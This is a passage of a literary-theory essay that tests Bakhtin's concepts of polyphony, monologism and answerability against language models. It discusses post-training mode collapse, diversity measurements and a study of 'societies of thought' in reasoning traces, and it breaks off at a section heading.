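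### An intermediate case in The Double

Bakhtin did not consider Dostoevsky's early short novel *The Double* polyphonic, although it is full of quarrelling voices. Its hero, Golyadkin, is a timid clerk who wants to manage without other people's approval and can't. One of his inner voices insists that he is just like everyone else and wants to go unnoticed. Another calls him "my young friend" and reassures him, as a substitute for the recognition that nobody gives him. He also hears the voice of other people, who do not recognise him.

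Then a second Golyadkin turns up at his office. According to Bakhtin, the double brings no new words or tones. At first he cringes like Golyadkin's timid voice, and later he taunts Golyadkin with the confident voice's affectionate phrases. The narrator also repeats Golyadkin's words with ridicule, telling the reader that Golyadkin is "all right", which is what Golyadkin keeps telling himself. Bakhtin observed that the author could put quotation marks around the narration at almost any point without changing its tone.

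The other characters take no real part in the plot, which unfolds inside Golyadkin's self-consciousness. Bakhtin found only the rudiments of polyphony here. He concluded that the voices interrupt one another everywhere but are "not yet three autonomous consciousnesses", and that authentic dialogue between separate minds came only in the long novels.

*The Double* is a warning to anyone who reads a chatbot's output, because it shows that a text can contain arguments, contradictions and mockery of its own phrases that all belong to one divided character. The same difficulty arises when people use "polyphony" for the competing mechanisms inside a network, since competition alone doesn't make those mechanisms autonomous.

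### Whether Dostoevsky gives up control

Critics have doubted from the beginning that even Dostoevsky meets the condition on the author. In *Dostoyevsky's Plurality of Voices*, Lunacharsky (1929), the first Soviet commissar for education, praised Bakhtin for describing the characters' independence more clearly than anyone before him. But Lunacharsky thought readers always know whose side Dostoevsky is on. In his view, Dostoevsky never preaches in his own person, but the construction of each novel leaves no doubt about what he believes.

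Lunacharsky also saw a difficulty in Bakhtin's wish to treat the novels as artistic wholes. If Dostoevsky knew his characters well enough to foresee their collisions and fit them into a whole, they are independent of him only with serious reservations. If he did not, the novel is an orchestra without a conductor or composer, and it is hard to say what makes it one work.

Bakhtin answered by allowing that a character's freedom is part of the author's design, which weakens the claim. The author creates the character's words, but in a way that lets them follow their own logic. On this reading, giving up the last word takes great skill, and an author can do it to a greater or lesser degree. That seems right, and it makes the condition easier to apply, because the reader can ask whether the story is rigged against a character without having to believe that the character is free of the writer's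 control.

Lunacharsky attributed the plurality of voices partly to a changing society and partly to Dostoevsky's own split consciousness. As a young man Dostoevsky had belonged to a radical circle, for which the state condemned him to death and then sent him to forced labour. He later came to defend the autocracy and the Church, but Lunacharsky thought that he never entirely convinced himself, and that this is why saintly characters such as Zosima and Alyosha don't win the arguments.

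The details are open to dispute, and Lunacharsky had political reasons for finding a suppressed revolutionary in Dostoevsky. But if he is even partly right, one person at odds with himself can write a novel full of convincing opponents, and the number of outlooks in a text is a poor guide to the number of minds behind it. A variety of voices in a model's output therefore can't show that the model contains many minds or that it contains none.

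### Three kinds of model output

Polyphony is a property of works, so the fairest test is of the text a model produces. The table applies the conditions for polyphony to a base model's output taken as a whole, an ordinary chatbot answer, and a dialogue between two characters that a chatbot writes on request.

| Condition | Base model's output as a whole | Ordinary chatbot answer | Two-character dialogue |
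|---|---|---|---|
| Several consciousnesses of full weight | Many outlooks, mostly in separate texts | One persona, which reports other people's views | Possible |
| Voices unmerged | Yes, but they seldom meet | No, one summary absorbs them | Depends on the scene |
| An active author | No one arranges the whole | Unclear | Unclear |
| No last word for the author | Yes, but only for want of an author | No, the persona sums up | Depends on the scene |

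A base model can continue a sermon in one run and an atheist pamphlet in another. It resembles a library that holds both Dostoevsky's novels and his opponents' journalism, which isn't a polyphonic novel because nobody has made the books confront one another. Lunacharsky mentions the theatre director Gordon Craig's suggestion that Shakespeare's plays contain the voices of more than one author. Whether or not this is true of Shakespeare, the idea fits a base model better than anything in Bakhtin's account of Dostoevsky, because the model's variety comes from the number of people who wrote its training text.

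The ordinary chatbot answer most clearly fails to be polyphonic. Suppose a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal, and the assistant sets out the case for personal choice, the case for protecting vulnerable patients, and some safeguards both sides might agree on. The assistant describes each view itself, without giving it a speaker who could object to the description. The user is the one independent consciousness in the full sense, since they can reject anything the assistant suggests about them.

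Written dialogue comes closest to polyphony. Suppose a model writes a scene in which two sisters argue about moving their father into a nursing home. The older sister promised him it would never happen, and the younger one gets up with him four times a night. The scene can be polyphonic even though one network writes both women's lines, since Dostoevsky wrote both Ivan and Alyosha. It also wouldn't matter much if the sisters sounded alike. Tolstoy complained that Dostoevsky's characters all speak the same language, and Bakhtin replied that characters' independence doesn't come from differences of style.

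Taking turns isn't enough either. Bakhtin denied that plays could be polyphonic, and Lunacharsky took his reason to be that characters in a play remain puppets of a plan. Lunacharsky thought this was absurd in Shakespeare's case, and Bakhtin later conceded that Shakespeare's plays contain the beginnings of polyphony. Each sister needs a case that the other can't absorb. If both end up agreeing that all that matters is how much they love him, the scene ends on a view that neither of them held. Their disagreement stays open if the younger sister says instead that she is tired of hearing about love from someone who sleeps through the night.

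A model could in principle write the better scene. The text would then meet the conditions on the characters, which leaves the question of who its author was. Bakhtin's author did both the choosing and the writing. Here the user chose the sisters and may have rejected three feeble endings, while the network supplied the line about sleeping through the night.

These tests also show why it is a mistake to call a model polyphonic for mixing many voices with no consciousness behind them. Bakhtin's polyphonic novel has more consciousnesses than an ordinary one, because the characters' stand beside the author's. A text with neither an author's consciousness nor independent characters is further from polyphony than *Little Dorrit* is. Readers who think a model has no consciousness could call it heteroglossic instead, since heteroglossia doesn't require one.

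Some researchers use the word more loosely and in the opposite direction. *The Dialogic Evolution of AI-Based Products* builds a "Polyphonic Model" of the exchanges between an AI product and the people with a stake in it, and counts the AI as a non-human participant. This would be polyphony in the strict sense only if the AI had an independent outlook, and including it in the model doesn't establish that.

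### The user in the author's place

*Bakhtinian Polyphony as an Epistemological Paradigm for Analyzing Authorship*, published in *Bakhtiniana* in August 2026, uses polyphony as a test of authorship. It argues that full authorship requires independent voices with their own values and a conscious person who selects and organises them, and that a language model supplies neither. The conscious person is the user, who chooses the instructions and so has a position similar to that of Bakhtin's polyphonic author. On this view, the model is an instrument, and using it does not diminish the user's authorship.

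The test is too strict if "polyphony" has Bakhtin's meaning. Few human writers would pass it, and texts that aren't polyphonic, such as tax guides, still have authors. One of the journal's reviewers saw this problem and asked for a revision that recognised dialogue in authorship without requiring a polyphonic text. In response, the published version widens polyphony to cover dialogism in general. The reviewer recommended publication but wrote that the revision circumvented the issue. With the wider meaning, polyphony adds little to the argument, which excludes the model from authorship by claiming that it isn't conscious.

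The user is also an odd candidate for a polyphonic author on the article's own premises. If the voices in the output have no independence, whoever arranges them is doing what Bakhtin's monologic author does. The description suits a novelist who spends an afternoon reworking the sisters' quarrel, but hardly the person who asked for a news item and got a joke about Hobday.

The conclusion rests on the remaining claim, which is about consciousness. The article discusses John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. It grants that Searle's argument is about understanding and doesn't extend to authorship. It also considers functionalism, the view that anything that performs the same functions as a conscious brain would be conscious, and objects that functionalists ignore experience. But functionalists hold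 that anything with the right functions would have experience, so replying that a machine has the functions but lacks the experience assumes that they are wrong.

The treatment of intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about something, has a similar gap. According to the article, Franz Brentano, Edmund Husserl and Daniel Dennett all make lived experience a condition of genuine intentional states. Dennett's work is poor support for this claim. He recommended the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires, and the article also quotes his view that the facts about the strategy's success are "perfectly objective". A follower of Dennett would try the strategy on a language model and see how well it predicted the model's behaviour.

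The article gives a sceptic no reason to accept its premise, though this doesn't show that models are conscious. D'Amato (2024), in *ChatGPT*, offers a more promising route to a similar conclusion, drawing on Michel Foucault to argue that a subject reflects on itself and takes part in forming itself, and that the systems of the time did neither. A sceptic can at least look for these capacities in a later system, where the answer may be different. Yanukovich (2025), in *The Digital Co-Author*, argues the opposite, that generative AI is turning from a passive tool into an active co-author and interlocutor. The line about sleeping through the night makes this somewhat plausible. Yet a system could contribute half the good lines in a scene and still be unable to answer for them.

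### GPT-4 as a named co-author

Matusov and colleagues listed Chat GPT as the second of their article's four authors, with OpenAI as its affiliation. Matusov admitted to the chatbot that "invite" was perhaps too strong a word, since it probably couldn't refuse. Following Bakhtin's principle that nobody should talk about a partner in dialogue behind their back, he showed GPT-4 his colleagues' comments about it and asked for its reply.

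The study used dialogical self theory, which the psychologist Hubert Hermans developed partly from Bakhtin. In this theory, a person's self contains many I-positions, such as "I as a parent" and "I as a professional", each with its own voice, and they can argue with each other. Matusov asked GPT-4 to summarise the theory and say whether it had such a self. He then gave it a dilemma from his own teaching. A student wanted to be excused from a compulsory course and to receive an A without doing any work. She argued that it was her education, that she was paying for it, and that a teacher should put students' interests above the institution's rules.

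GPT-4 acknowledged her autonomy but objected that an unearned grade would be unfair to other students and that a teacher has to ensure that students learn. It suggested that Matusov explain the course's value to her, offer her an independent project if the university allowed it, and consult his colleagues or superiors. Matusov counted six positions in the reply. He asked GPT-4 whether they were voices, which an author believes and will risk a reputation to defend, or only viewpoints, which their generator could reverse on request. GPT-4 agreed that they were viewpoints.

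This agreement is weak evidence because Matusov's question contained both definitions and made clear which one he favoured. He also relied on the claim that GPT-4 would easily produce the opposite advice, but the published exchange doesn't show him trying to get it. Even if GPT-4 had produced it, that wouldn't show that it lacked a view, since a debating coach can argue either side on request and still have one.

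Matusov also reported that GPT-4 showed no double-voicedness. He wrote that when it presented other people's positions, it did not embed its own evaluation in them, as people often do. The reply about the student makes this doubtful. In his part of the same article, Smith noticed that the advice favoured compliance with the institution over responsibility to the student, and he attributed such middle-ground answers to the system's designers. Favouring one side is an evaluation, whatever its source. The reply may not be double-voiced in the way Dickens's prose is, because GPT-4 placed its objection after the student's argument instead of slipping it into her words. But the reply is not a neutral list of perspectives, because it accepts her premise about autonomy and then steers her back towards coursework.

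One claim in Matusov's study undermines its method. Matusov asked GPT-4 to consider Russell Crowe playing the mathematician John Nash. If the actor and screenwriters do their work well enough, no analysis of the words can distinguish the film's talk about mathematics from a real mathematician's. Matusov concluded that no text can show whether a position is personal. He locates the difference in the living body of whoever holds the position, with its pains, desires and interests. If so, three weeks of chat could not have revealed that GPT-4 lacked I-positions. That conclusion follows from GPT-4's lack of a body, which was already known before the chat.

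Matusov argues that a difference in a text becomes information only when it makes a difference to the life of an organism. A person who defends an unpopular view, for example, can lose friends, sleep or a job. The stronger claim, that only a living body could put something at stake for a speaker, is less clear, and the article gives little argument for it. Shugurova's additional reason, that ChatGPT can't start a conversation without a prompt, is outdated. It describes the chat interface of 2023, and a developer can put a similar network into a program that writes first.

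### Who answers for the words

In his early ethics, Bakhtin called what Matusov found missing "answerability", meaning responsibility for one's words and acts. The Russian term, like the English one, contains the word "answer", and an answerable speaker both replies when challenged and bears the consequences of what they said. Bakhtin thought each person occupies a place in the world that nobody else can occupy, and so has no alibi, meaning that they can't avoid responsibility by claiming to have been, morally speaking, somewhere else.

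Suppose the user who asked for the news item skims it, misses the joke and prints it in the parish newsletter. Hobday is hurt and wants to know who thinks his nineteen years of service are funny. The user is the obvious person to answer him, because she chose to print the item and can apologise, publish a correction and face people's disapproval at the next meeting. *Dialog-IA* concludes more generally that human beings must answer for how they create and use such systems.

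The company that made the model shares some of the responsibility. It chose the training data and shaped the assistant's manner, and it could have tested whether the system mocks people without being asked. It is therefore answerable for the system's tendency to mock, though hardly for the word "eleven". A court can deal with a company easily, but Bakhtin's ethics is harder to apply to one. His ethics concerns a particular person acting from a particular place, whereas hundreds of people made the decisions behind a model's manner, and some of them have left the company.

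The model can answer in the limited sense of replying. If Hobday typed his complaint into the conversation, the assistant would probably explain the joke, apologise and offer a kinder version. But the apology would affect only that conversation, and only while someone continued it. The trained model lasts longer, but the complaint does not change it unless the developers use it in further training, so an hour later the same model could write the same sentence about another councillor.

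When Smith raised the conventions of promising, GPT-4 replied that it could reproduce the form of a promise but could neither intend to keep it nor do anything beyond generating text. A model with access to an email account can now send a correction it has promised. Keeping a promise also requires that what is said in one conversation govern what happens in later ones. Memory and further training could make this possible, and there would then be something lasting that could be answerable, though whether it would suffer any consequences is a separate question.

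Matusov and colleagues argue that people who say their own behaviour just happens to them take up a position by refusing responsibility, and others can hold them to it. They see GPT-4's denials differently, because the model is incapable of bearing responsibility and so only states a fact. By that reasoning, "the computer wrote it" is an alibi when the user or the company says it, and they could be responsible even for a joke nobody meant. The landlord could likewise be responsible for a letter whose wording nobody had meant.

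## How post-training narrows many voices toward one

A base model can continue almost any kind of text in the style of the people who write it, but the chatbots that developers make from base models tend to answer in a recognisable style of their own. The assistant's apology to Hobday, for example, would probably be courteous, balanced and slightly too long, as would its apology to anyone else. Some readers of Bakhtin conclude that chatbots are monologic, meaning that they subordinate all the voices they use to one final point of view.

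### Centripetal and centrifugal forces

In "Discourse in the Novel", Bakhtin described two opposite pressures on every language. Centripetal forces pull it towards one official form. His examples include the medieval church's "one language of truth", Leibniz's idea of a universal grammar, and the victory of one dialect over its neighbours. Centrifugal forces pull it apart and keep it heteroglot. While court poets helped build a national language, clowns and street singers at fairs mocked the speech of scholars, monks and knights, and treated no language as the proper one.

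Bakhtin thought that a single correct language is never a finished fact. People posit it and keep working towards it against the variety around them. Their effort still limits that variety and guarantees some mutual understanding. Both the pull towards a single language and the variety that resists it shape every utterance. For example, a tenant writing to a landlord follows standard spelling and the conventions of a formal letter, but calls the rent increase a "hike".

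Monologism results when centripetal forces prevail within a text. Bakhtin describes it most clearly in discussing an extreme towards which he thought poetry tends. At that extreme, a poet may write about conflict and doubt, but the language of the poem is not open to dispute. Other social languages can appear, usually in a character's speech, but only as objects on display, without offering a view of the world that could compete with the poet's.

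Whether a text is monologic therefore depends more on how it ranks its voices than on how many styles it contains. A text with a dozen social languages is still monologic if one of them is used to judge the others and no voice in the text can dispute that judgment.

### Two arguments that chatbots are monologic

Duque-Pereira and Moura (2025), in *Monologismo Algorítmico e Dialogismo Simulado*, analysed four answers from a single ChatGPT session running GPT-4.5. They asked what constructivism in education is, how to deal with indiscipline in class, what the Industrial Revolutions were, and whether people should use AI for academic work. They examined each answer under six headings, including heteroglossia, polyphony and ideology.

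Duque-Pereira and Moura found extreme politeness, cautious optimism and a lack of sharp criticism throughout the chatbot's answers. They named this pattern "algorithmic monologism" and described the algorithm as a centripetal force. The answer on constructivism listed Jean Piaget, Lev Vygotsky and Jerome Bruner without mentioning that they disagreed. The one on indiscipline recommended clear rules, good relationships and attention to pupils' circumstances, without mentioning that a teacher may have to choose between them. The history answer reported a general improvement in living standards and added, in brackets, that it was unequal. Asked whether to use AI for academic work, the chatbot replied that the real question was how to use it.

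The brackets are a good example of what Duque-Pereira and Moura mean, because the sentence mentions the people who did badly out of industrialisation but its verdict doesn't take them into account. But four answers can't show how the system usually behaves, and the later answers may also resemble the earlier ones because the model had those in its context. Duque-Pereira and Moura acknowledge that their corpus is small and say they weren't aiming for a representative sample.

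The lack of a human comparison is a more serious problem. Asking for an explanation of constructivism is asking for something like an encyclopedia entry. Human encyclopedists also smooth over the differences between Piaget and Vygotsky, so the genre may be monologic whether a person or a model writes it.

Duque-Pereira and Moura's other reason is that every voice passes through the same model, but all of Dostoevsky's characters passed through Dostoevsky.

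For *Large language models adapt the political unconscious and repress heteroglossia*, Geal (2026) asked Google's Gemini for stories about social problems such as poverty, revolution and environmental disaster, and found that it consistently adapted established narrative conventions. These conventions provide what the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson called an "imaginary resolution of a real contradiction", meaning that the story settles a conflict that society has not settled. In an invented example, a girl from a flooded village wins a scholarship and comes home to design a sea wall, but nobody asks why the village never had one. Geal concludes that the model expresses the ideas of the ruling class while presenting them as an impartial synthesis of data.

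Fiction is a better test than school explanations, because a story can leave a conflict open and still work as a story. But Geal's evidence consists of examples from a series of prompts, which are better evidence that Gemini writes stories that resolve their conflicts than of how often it does so. The conclusion also depends on the premise that conventional stories serve a ruling class. A reader who rejects that premise can accept all the examples and attribute them to the fact that most published stories resolve their conflicts. Jameson's idea also makes counterexamples hard to find, since a story in which the revolution succeeds resolves the contradiction in imagination just as well as one in which reform prevents the revolution.

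For Bakhtin, every utterance involves both heteroglossia and centripetal force, so it is more useful to ask which way post-training moves a model, and how far, than to treat the two as alternatives, as Geal does.

### How rewarding preferred answers concentrates probability

Suppose a pupil asks a base model what the Industrial Revolution was, and its answers fall into four styles. Raters score the answers, and developers train the model to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities. If the training finds the best compromise between the two aims, the result is

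new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each product must be divided by the sum of the products. β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β gives the scores more weight. The figures in the table are invented, and real training only approximates the formula.

| Style of answer | Before | Average score | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
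| Balanced summary | 0.40 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Trade unionist's account | 0.25 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Factory owner's account | 0.20 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Comic account | 0.15 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Effective number of styles | 3.7 | | 2.5 | 1.7 |

With β at 0.5, multiplying the summary's 0.40 by e⁴, about 54.6, gives 21.8. The other three products are 1.85, 1.48 and 0.15, so the total is 25.3 and the summary's share is 0.86. The last row measures variety as the exponential of the distribution's entropy. A value of 3 means the answers are as varied as three equally common styles would be.

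The raters in this example liked the summary one point better and had nothing against the trade unionist, but training turned their mild preference into a large majority for the summary.

Concentration can happen even when raters have no reason to prefer one style. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports earlier research in which annotators tended to favour responses to which a base model gave high probability, even among equally correct ones. Suppose the four styles are equally good and the score reflects only this bias, so it equals β times the logarithm of the old probability. The formula then squares each old probability and divides by the sum of the squares. The summary rises from 0.40 to 0.56, and the comic account falls from 0.15 to 0.08. Collecting more ratings would measure the bias more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

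Developers often score responses with a reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings, which can add another distortion. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores correlated less with the average human rating among responses that people rated about equally. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because correlations shrink when the ratings barely differ. But if a reward model scores equally good answers differently, training can still amplify that difference.

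*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this concentration by its common name, mode collapse. In statistics, the mode is the most frequent value. Mode collapse isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on example texts can leave a model less varied or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. Narrowing is more typical of training on preferences.

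### Measurements of style

The best evidence that post-training changes style comes from comparing models before and after it. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared each result with what the human author had written next, using 66 features of vocabulary, grammar and rhetoric compiled by the linguist Douglas Biber.

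GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". It used nominalisations, which are nouns such as "development" formed from verbs or adjectives, about twice as often as people did. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its texts. The base versions of Meta's Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates than the post-trained versions, even though the post-trained versions were meant to follow instructions and had been told to match the sample. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Only the Llama models allowed this comparison, because OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all six models.

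Chatbots can have a narrower range and still differ from one another in style. The GPT-4o models avoided joining clauses with words such as "and", whereas the Llama models did so more than people do. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the human texts and the six models apart, and it was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing. It mostly confused larger and smaller versions of the same model. An article in Scientific American calls such habits idiolects, the linguist's term for one person's way of using a language.

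Repetition is another sign of narrowing. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), human writers used a wider range of words and phrases than language models did. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the models' text and 870 times in the large human corpus.

Models also narrow the style of people who use them to write. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with a model's help had half as many pronouns, with impersonal arguments replacing those from the writer's own experience. Even when instructed to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent.

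*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that the complexity of online writing varied less after ChatGPT launched, though other changes in the same period could have contributed. An experiment in the same project gives firmer evidence about the cause. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published study, three models rewrote thousands of human texts, which reduced the variation in complexity by 21 to 50 percent. In 87 percent of cases, the rewritten text scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original.

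When a model rewrites texts, it can make their styles more alike while leaving most of the content in place. A tenant's case for rent control would still be a case for rent control. But a similarity score could miss the loss of an accent. If a model turned Dickens's "what a rich man!" into "he was very wealthy", the sentence would keep the fact but lose the dinner guests' admiration and Dickens's indignation at them.

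### Measurements of content

Jiang and colleagues studied whether models also repeat one another's ideas. In their main analysis, they collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. A separate program converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity among one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

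These figures look less dramatic beside a suitable baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out that answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length, so they will be fairly similar even when their ideas differ. They measured the similarity of pairs of responses from the original study that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The models do still repeat themselves. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the baseline rate, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

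Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of them compared time to a river. This may be a collapse in variety, or it may reflect human habit, since people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. To find out, someone would have to ask people for metaphors under the same conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale with online workers, but they didn't use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

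Neither study compared base models with their post-trained versions, so neither shows how much of the repetition post-training causes. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and text written by other models as possible causes. The standard sampling settings in both studies also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which removes some unusual answers regardless of the model's training.

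### Whether the other voices are still there

In the formula for rewarded training, a style's probability never falls to zero if it starts above zero. With β at 0.5, the comic account of the Industrial Revolution still appears about once in 170 answers. It becomes more likely if the pupil asks for it, because the base model was already more likely to write comedy after such a request and raters give higher scores to answers that do what the user asked. Post-training can therefore narrow the range of styles a model uses by default while making it better at adopting other styles on request.

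Duque-Pereira and Moura accept part of this. They write that telling the model to "act as" someone would have produced a less neutral answer. They still expect it to soften critical, ironic or indignant voices, though their four questions didn't test this.

Verbalized sampling, a technique introduced in 2025, is meant to recover variety without asking for a particular voice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A request for one joke tends to get the most typical joke, while a typical list of five contains five different ones. The technique doesn't change the model's parameters, so the trained model must already have been able to produce the extra jokes.

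Most of the gain in diversity seems to come from asking for a list of answers, and the stated probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking a model to generate all the answers. On simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 87 percent of the possible answers when it stated probabilities and 93 percent when it didn't. A small Llama model covered 94 percent with probabilities and 92 percent without.

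Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for example by telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, the responses from all the models together then varied along 120 dimensions of the embedding space instead of 44. But when a language model sorted the same responses by their main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The instruction to write as a poet clearly made the wording more varied, but it is less clear that it produced more ideas.

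Models also keep some of their own style when asked to write in another voice. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated particular people's reviews, but each model's imitations still formed a distinct cluster. Reinhart and colleagues found something similar when post-trained models continued other people's texts. The claim that post-training suppresses other voices without removing them is therefore partly right. A user can still get a trade unionist's speech, but it may contain more participles than a trade unionist would use.

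Even a perfect imitation wouldn't settle whether the chatbot is monologic, because Bakhtin allowed other voices into a monologic poem as things on display. Suppose the chatbot writes the trade unionist's speech and then adds a paragraph explaining that historians take a more balanced view. The added paragraph gives the assistant the last word and puts the speech on display. If the chatbot stops at the end of the speech, nothing in the text overrules the trade unionist. The same trained model can write both versions, so monologism is a property of particular texts, and a model can at most tend towards it.

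### A uniform voice and a unified speaker

Several people can produce text in one consistent voice, which readers may naturally attribute to a single speaker. Suppose a government ministry is "delighted to announce" a rural bus scheme in a March press release. In October, under a new minister, it closes that scheme and is "delighted to announce" a different one that will "build on the success" of the first. The press officer who wrote the March release has left, and the one who wrote the October release thinks both schemes are a waste of money. The two releases still sound alike because a style guide and a chain of approvals kept them in the same voice.

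That voice includes both a style and an outlook in which every change is progress and nobody is ever at fault. But officials don't have to believe this, and the releases don't express a consistent view of rural buses. Dickens does the opposite in *Little Dorrit*, where he uses many borrowed voices but shows the same contempt for Merdle's admirers throughout.

A chatbot's uniform voice is poor evidence that the trained model has unified beliefs or goals. Geal attributes the voice to the ruling class, and Duque-Pereira and Moura attribute it to the company that built the system, but its uniformity is poor evidence for these claims too. Either group may have influenced the output, but the uniformity could also come from thousands of raters who each slightly preferred the more familiar answer.

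A villager who wants to know whether the ministry still supports the buses would learn more from the timetable than from a press release. The ministry may still have a firm policy, and the press release may state it accurately.

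## Voices in reasoning traces and competing mechanisms inside the network

Many recent language models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, an intermediate text in which they try approaches, check results and start again. The trace is something like the minutes of a ministry's meetings, which might record one official attacking a bus scheme and another defending it, while the ministry's press release leaves the debate out. Developers train these reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more probable.

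Reasoning traces often read like arguments, and some researchers conclude that the model is simulating a group of people. Other researchers find many mechanisms inside the network contributing to a single answer. Both groups describe the model as having many voices, but they are making separate claims. A model can write a trace that reads like an argument when no argument took place inside the network, and many mechanisms can contribute to an answer without conflicting.

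### Arguments in reasoning traces

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models do better because they simulate a conversation among several perspectives. Co-author James Evans had earlier helped argue that language models are cultural technologies. The paper cites Bakhtin for the idea that human thought is an internal conversation, but the "dialogic self" it attributes to him is closer to the theory Hermans later built on his work.

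Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four instruction-tuned models trained as assistants but not to reason at length. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four conversational behaviours in each trace. The table compares each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model from the same family. It shows the percentage-point difference in the share of traces that contained each behaviour more than once, adjusted for the problem and the length of the trace.

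| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +35 | +46 |
| Shifting to another perspective | +21 | +38 |
| Conflict between perspectives | +1 | +29 |
| Reconciling perspectives | +19 | +34 |

The +1 for conflict in DeepSeek-R1 could easily be chance. This makes the idea of a society harder to support, because one person working alone also asks questions, answers them and changes approach. DeepSeek-R1 writes longer traces, so it may still produce more conflict in total, but at equal length it produced no more than its instruction-tuned relative. Kim and colleagues report this figure only in a supplement.

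The judge also counted the perspectives in each trace, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective, and assigned every passage to one of them. In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." The judge found seven perspectives in the trace. One proposed new wordings, and another objected that a proposal had added "deep-seated", which was not in the original. In the trace for a chemistry problem, the judge found five perspectives, including a sceptical checker and a strategist who weighed the multiple-choice options. It found only one in the instruction-tuned model's answer to the same problem.

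The personalities inferred from the reasoning models' traces differed more from one another in four of the five traits on the questionnaire, especially agreeableness and neuroticism. They differed less in conscientiousness, and nearly all of them appeared hard-working.

To validate the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 public debates with two to eight participants. They removed the speakers' names and ran the words together into one block. The judge's count of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number. The judge assigned 82 percent of the words to the right speaker in debates with two speakers, 76 percent with three and 69 percent with four.

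### Strengthening one conversational feature

Counting perspectives can't show whether they help, so Kim and colleagues tested this by changing the calculations inside a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Kim and colleagues chose one that responds to words such as "Oh!" when they express surprise or realisation. About 66 percent of the passages that activated it were conversational.

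At every token, they added this feature to the network's internal state:

h′ = h + s × d

Here h is the list of numbers that makes up the state at one layer, d is the feature's direction, and s is the strength of the push. The model then played Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model solved 27.1 percent of 1,024 problems without the push, 54.8 percent with s at 10, and 23.8 percent with s at −10.

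The push also increased all four conversational behaviours, along with checking, which rose by about six instances per trace. In a published example, the numbers are 46, 54, 52 and 77 and the target is 75. Without the push, the model breaks the rules by using 2.5 and 1.5, which it wasn't given, and submits a wrong answer. With the push, it repeatedly writes "Wait", abandons many attempts, and eventually finds (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

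This is good evidence that the feature affects how well the model solves these problems, but weaker evidence that conversation does. Repeated attempts help in Countdown, so anything that makes a model reject its last attempt and try another should improve accuracy. The accuracy figures don't control for trace length, so some of the gain may come from longer searches. Kim and colleagues also steered other features chosen at random, and conversational ones raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than non-conversational ones. Most of the gain of nearly 28 points therefore seems to depend on this particular feature, which may not be specific to conversation, since people also say "Oh!" when they are alone.

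The push also activated a wider range of features that another AI system had labelled as relating to personality or expertise. Those labels are very broad. The expertise label covered 15,436 of the 32,768 features, including programming terms and financial concepts, so a trace that merely covered more subjects would appear to contain more experts.

### Rewarding only correct answers

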